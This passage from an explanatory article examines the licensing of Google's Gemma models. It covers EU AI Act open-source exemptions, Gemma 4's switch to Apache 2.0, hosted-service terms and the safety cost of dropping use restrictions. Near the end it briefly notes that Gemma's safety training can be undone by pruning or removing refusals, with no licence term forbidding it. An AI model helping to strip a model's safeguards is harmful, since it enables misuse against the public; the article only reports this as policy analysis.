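Nearly 60 per cent of the models had no stated licence. About 23 per cent used Apache 2.0, by far the most common licence, followed by MIT, another standard open-source licence. A small but growing share used companies' own licences. Toscano observed that these typically borrow open-source language, granting rights to use, study, modify and share a model, but then add restrictions that take away part of those rights.

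Missing licences may be a bigger practical problem than restrictive ones, because someone who finds a model without a licence cannot easily tell what they may do with it, whereas a Gemma user could at least read its terms.

Toscano also looked at what the large developers had published. Google was already using an ordinary open-source licence for most of its models. Of its 1,050 models in this second sample, 638 were under Apache 2.0 and 329 were under the Gemma terms. Several other companies did something similar, using standard licences for smaller or older models and their own terms for the best-known ones.

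### What the label is worth in European law

In the European Union, a model's open-source status affects its developer's legal duties. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its rules. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

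A company with an exempt model does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk do not get the exemption. While the law was still in draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that such an exemption would make open-source status very attractive to companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

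What a company calls its model makes no difference, because the test is what the licence permits. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that would disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model
- a limit based on the number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses

The Gemma terms contain none of these. Llama's do, since Meta restricts commercial use above a certain number of users.

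Paragraph 80 of the guidelines says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from rules on attribution and on sharing under the same or comparable terms. However, paragraph 84 allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Open Source Definition has no such exception, so a licence could fail the Open Source Initiative's test and still count as open source under EU law.

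Some of Google's bans might pass. The ban on automated decisions about housing or social welfare protects fundamental rights, although Google might have to explain why it also covers decisions in a person's favour. The ban on sexually explicit content is harder to justify as a response to a significant risk, because it covers legal material about fictional adults. The ban on content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people" is hardly specific.

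Google's other powers are a bigger obstacle to the exemption. Under paragraph 80, a licence must guarantee that the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model. That guarantee is hard to reconcile with Google's rights to end the licence over any breach and to ban more uses. So the Gemma terms probably do not qualify, though a regulator who read paragraph 84 generously could disagree.

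The exemption matters only for models large enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission presumes that a model may qualify if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. It trained Gemma 2B on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.4 × 10²², so the smaller model probably falls below the threshold and would not need the exemption.

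Google also has until 2 August 2027 to bring Gemma 3 and its predecessors into compliance, because they were already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The paperwork that the exemption saves is a minor expense for a company of Google's size.

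Open-source status could become more valuable if EU funding depended on it. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU adopt the Open Source AI Definition as the minimum standard for funding and reward developers who are more open than that. Models under the Gemma Terms of Use would not meet that standard, even if the Commission accepted all of Google's bans as reasonable safety measures.

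## Gemma 4's move to the Apache 2.0 licence

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first time it had given a Gemma model a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The model came in four sizes, from one that runs on a phone to one with 31 billion parameters. In June Google added a fifth size under the same licence. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a model for laptops.

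Google wrote in its release post that it had listened to feedback and wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers". On its Open Source Blog, it said that people could now build on Gemma "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", referring to Google's own earlier terms. It also said that developers would gain control because they could run Gemma 4 privately on their own machines, but they could already do that with the first Gemma. Google did not explain in either post why it no longer needed the restrictions it had defended in 2024.

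Competition was probably another reason for the change. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reported that the largest Gemma 4 model scored 85.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5 27B scored 85.8 per cent. Willison noted that Qwen3.5 was also under Apache 2.0. If Gemma 4 had kept Google's old terms, a company choosing between two models that close would have had good reason to choose Qwen.

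Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the change "a huge milestone", according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). He was hardly a neutral judge, since Hugging Face distributes the model and, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*, Google supplied his statement to the press. The Next Web considered the licence the most commercially important part of the launch because the old terms had prevented some companies from using Gemma, though it didn't name any.

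Downloads rose quickly afterwards. Google counted just over 400 million downloads of all Gemma models in the 25 months before Gemma 4. On 20 August, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that the total had passed one billion, so people had downloaded Gemma nearly 600 million times in less than five months. The licence may have helped, but Gemma 4 was also a much better model. Google DeepMind's page *Gemma 4 31B* reports that this version, the largest, scored 89.2 per cent on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 20.8 per cent for the largest Gemma 3.

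### What Apache 2.0 allows

Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the work. Google could release a future Gemma under stricter terms, but it can't withdraw the licence for Gemma 4 from people who already have it.

Apache 2.0 contains no list of banned uses and does not link to a policy that Google could rewrite. It also has no clause allowing Google to restrict use remotely, and nothing in it requires a user to delete the model. Someone who only runs Gemma 4 on their own computer has no conditions to meet.

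Apache 2.0 also gives developers some benefits that have little to do with remote restriction. Section 3 of the licence lets them use any Google patents that the model relies on, whereas the old Terms do not mention patents. Apache 2.0 also does not name a court, so a developer in Poland no longer has to agree in advance to settle disputes in Santa Clara County, California.

Google has also given up its claim over models that people train on Gemma's output. Apache 2.0 defines a derivative work as an original work of authorship based on the licensed one. A model trained this way contains none of Gemma 4's weights, so it probably falls outside that definition. Even if a court disagreed, the developer would only have to include some notices when distributing it.

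People who distribute Gemma 4 or a modified version of it must still include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep existing copyright and attribution notices. The licence does not let them use Google's trademarks to promote their own product. Google gives no warranty and excludes most liability, as it did before. Anyone who sues claiming that Gemma 4 infringes a patent loses the patent licence but keeps the copyright licence.

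Google did not make the first of these conditions especially easy to meet. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out that the page for one of the smaller Gemma 4 models named Apache 2.0 but did not include its text. Google owns the rights it is licensing, so the omission didn't breach the licence, but anyone passing on the files would have to find a copy elsewhere.

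Under Gemma 4's licence, the benefits firm from the earlier example could let the model approve and refuse claims, though welfare, discrimination and data protection law would still apply. It could also train a student model for any purpose and sell the result to councils under its own contract, with a copy of Apache 2.0 for the parts that came from Google. Google could not make the firm or the councils delete anything.

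The company DeepReinforce used this freedom in June 2026, when it released Ornith-1.0, a family of coding models built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, under the MIT licence, which has no use restrictions. Willison checked the licences of the underlying models and thought they allowed this. If DeepReinforce had built on Gemma 3, it would have had to impose Google's use restrictions on everyone who downloaded the Gemma-based versions.

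Whether model weights can be copyrighted is uncertain, but this matters much less for Gemma 4. If they can't be, users don't need Google's permission, and having it does them no harm.

### Which models remain under the old terms

Google did not relicense its earlier models. In the Gemma Terms of Use dated the day before Gemma 4's release, it kept all its old powers over the models listed in the appendix, including the right to restrict their use remotely.

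Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 all came out under the Gemma Terms, as did EmbeddingGemma, a small model for searching text that Google released in September 2025. Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)* also lists three other models under those terms: CodeGemma, which writes code; RecurrentGemma, which uses a different architecture; and PaliGemma, which reads images.

Google released many other Gemma models before Gemma 4. Hugging Face lists Gemma 3n, T5Gemma, FunctionGemma and TranslateGemma among Google's collections, and Google Cloud's *Use Gemma open models* includes ShieldGemma 2, which checks the safety of images, and TxGemma, for research on medical treatments. Google called Gemma 4 the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0, so the earlier models must originally have had some other licence, though not necessarily the same one. Developers can check the page for the particular model.

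The release of Gemma 4 therefore doesn't free a company that has adapted Gemma 3 from the old terms. The company can repeat the work on Gemma 4. But if it trains Gemma 4 on Gemma 3's outputs so that the new model performs similarly to the old one, the result arguably counts as a Model Derivative of Gemma 3, and Google's restrictions would then apply to it. Training on the company's original data avoids the problem.

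Google has kept to Apache 2.0 since April. In June it released DiffusionGemma, an experimental model for generating text very quickly, which Willison described as Apache-licensed. In late November 2026, the home page of Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still promoted Gemma 4 as the current generation.

### Gemma 4 as a hosted service

Apache 2.0 covers the weights. It does not oblige Google to let anyone use Gemma 4 on Google's servers, and anyone who does must follow Google's service terms.

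According to the reply on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M could build a personal tool on Gemma 4 through AI Studio, or connect the model to other companies' coding tools, as long as the content complied with Google's use policy. This is presumably Google's general policy for generative AI rather than the one written for Gemma. Reselling free access, getting round the request limits, or running a public product on the free tier would break the terms. Google may use what people type into the free tier to improve its products, but does not train on data from paying customers.

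These rules don't apply to anyone who downloads the model. Google can still withdraw Gemma 4 from AI Studio, as it did with an earlier Gemma model after Senator Blackburn complained. Customers who depended on the service would then have to find another host or run the weights themselves.

Other hosts can add terms too. NVIDIA offers a trial service for DiffusionGemma under its own trial terms and model licence. Under "Additional Information" it lists Apache 2.0, but also the Gemma Terms of Use and the Prohibited Use Policy. The old documents may be left over from the pages for earlier models, but a customer would have to ask NVIDIA whether Google's bans still apply.

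### Whether Gemma 4 is open source AI

According to *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4*, an article on the news site Techstrong, the new licence moved Gemma from "open weights" to "open source". This is true of the licence on the weights, but the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI also requires detailed information about the training data, and Google has published very little.

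*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the training data as a large and diverse collection of web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff of January 2025. Google gave somewhat more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form that EU law requires even from developers of open-source models. Google disclosed there that it had used its Gemini 3 models to generate some of the data. In the section on user data, it wrote that it trains AI models on information from people who use its products, including their chats with Gemini.

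The form also has fields for a list of large public datasets and a summary of the most relevant domain names the company crawled. Google filled in both with general descriptions, such as publicly available websites from the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors", and did not name any datasets or websites. Another developer could not use these answers to assemble similar training data. So although Gemma 4 has an open-source licence, it probably does not meet the definition of open source AI. Google accurately calls it "open-weight" in its technical report.

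The EU's open-source exemption depends more on a model's licence than on disclosure of its training data. Apache 2.0 removes the obstacles that the old terms created, so Gemma 4 has a much better claim to the exemption than Gemma 3, even though Google discloses only slightly more about its training data.

### What the change costs in safety

In 2024 Google presented its terms as a safeguard against malicious actors. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* still says that Google must weigh the benefits of openness against malicious use, but its safety chapter does not mention licence terms. Google now relies on measures it takes before release and on advice to developers.

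Google filtered personal and other sensitive information out of the training data and trained the models to follow policies against child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It tested the models without a separate safety filter and reported "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category. It did not publish the violation rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements were.

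This training replaces only some of the old bans. A model can learn to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions because the danger is clear from the request. But a request to assess a housing claim doesn't show whether a caseworker will review the assessment or the council's software will reject the claimant automatically. The old policy prohibited such automated decisions, and Google has not replaced that ban with anything binding.

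The safety training is also fairly easy to undo. Pruning research cited by Henderson and Lemley showed this for other models. Removing Gemma's refusals broke the old terms' policy against getting round safety filters, but Gemma 4's licence does not forbid it.

Criminals were unlikely to obey the old terms, and they could already use Qwen 3.5, which was about as capable and had no such restrictions. Losing the terms matters more when a company hosts the model for users, because Google can no longer cite them when it asks the host to cut off a fraudster. It would have to rely on the host's rules or on the law. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says Google will keep "monitoring downstream model usage", but does not explain how, or what Google would do about any misuse it found.

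Neither The Next Web nor The Decoder quoted anyone who objected to dropping the restrictions. But the case that McDuff and colleagues made for use restrictions still applies, because Google can no longer use the licence to stop people using Gemma 4 for work it does badly. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's limitations and intended uses, but users are free to ignore these warnings. A hospital's lawyers would probably still take them seriously, because the hospital could be liable if it ignored a known fault and a patient came to harm.
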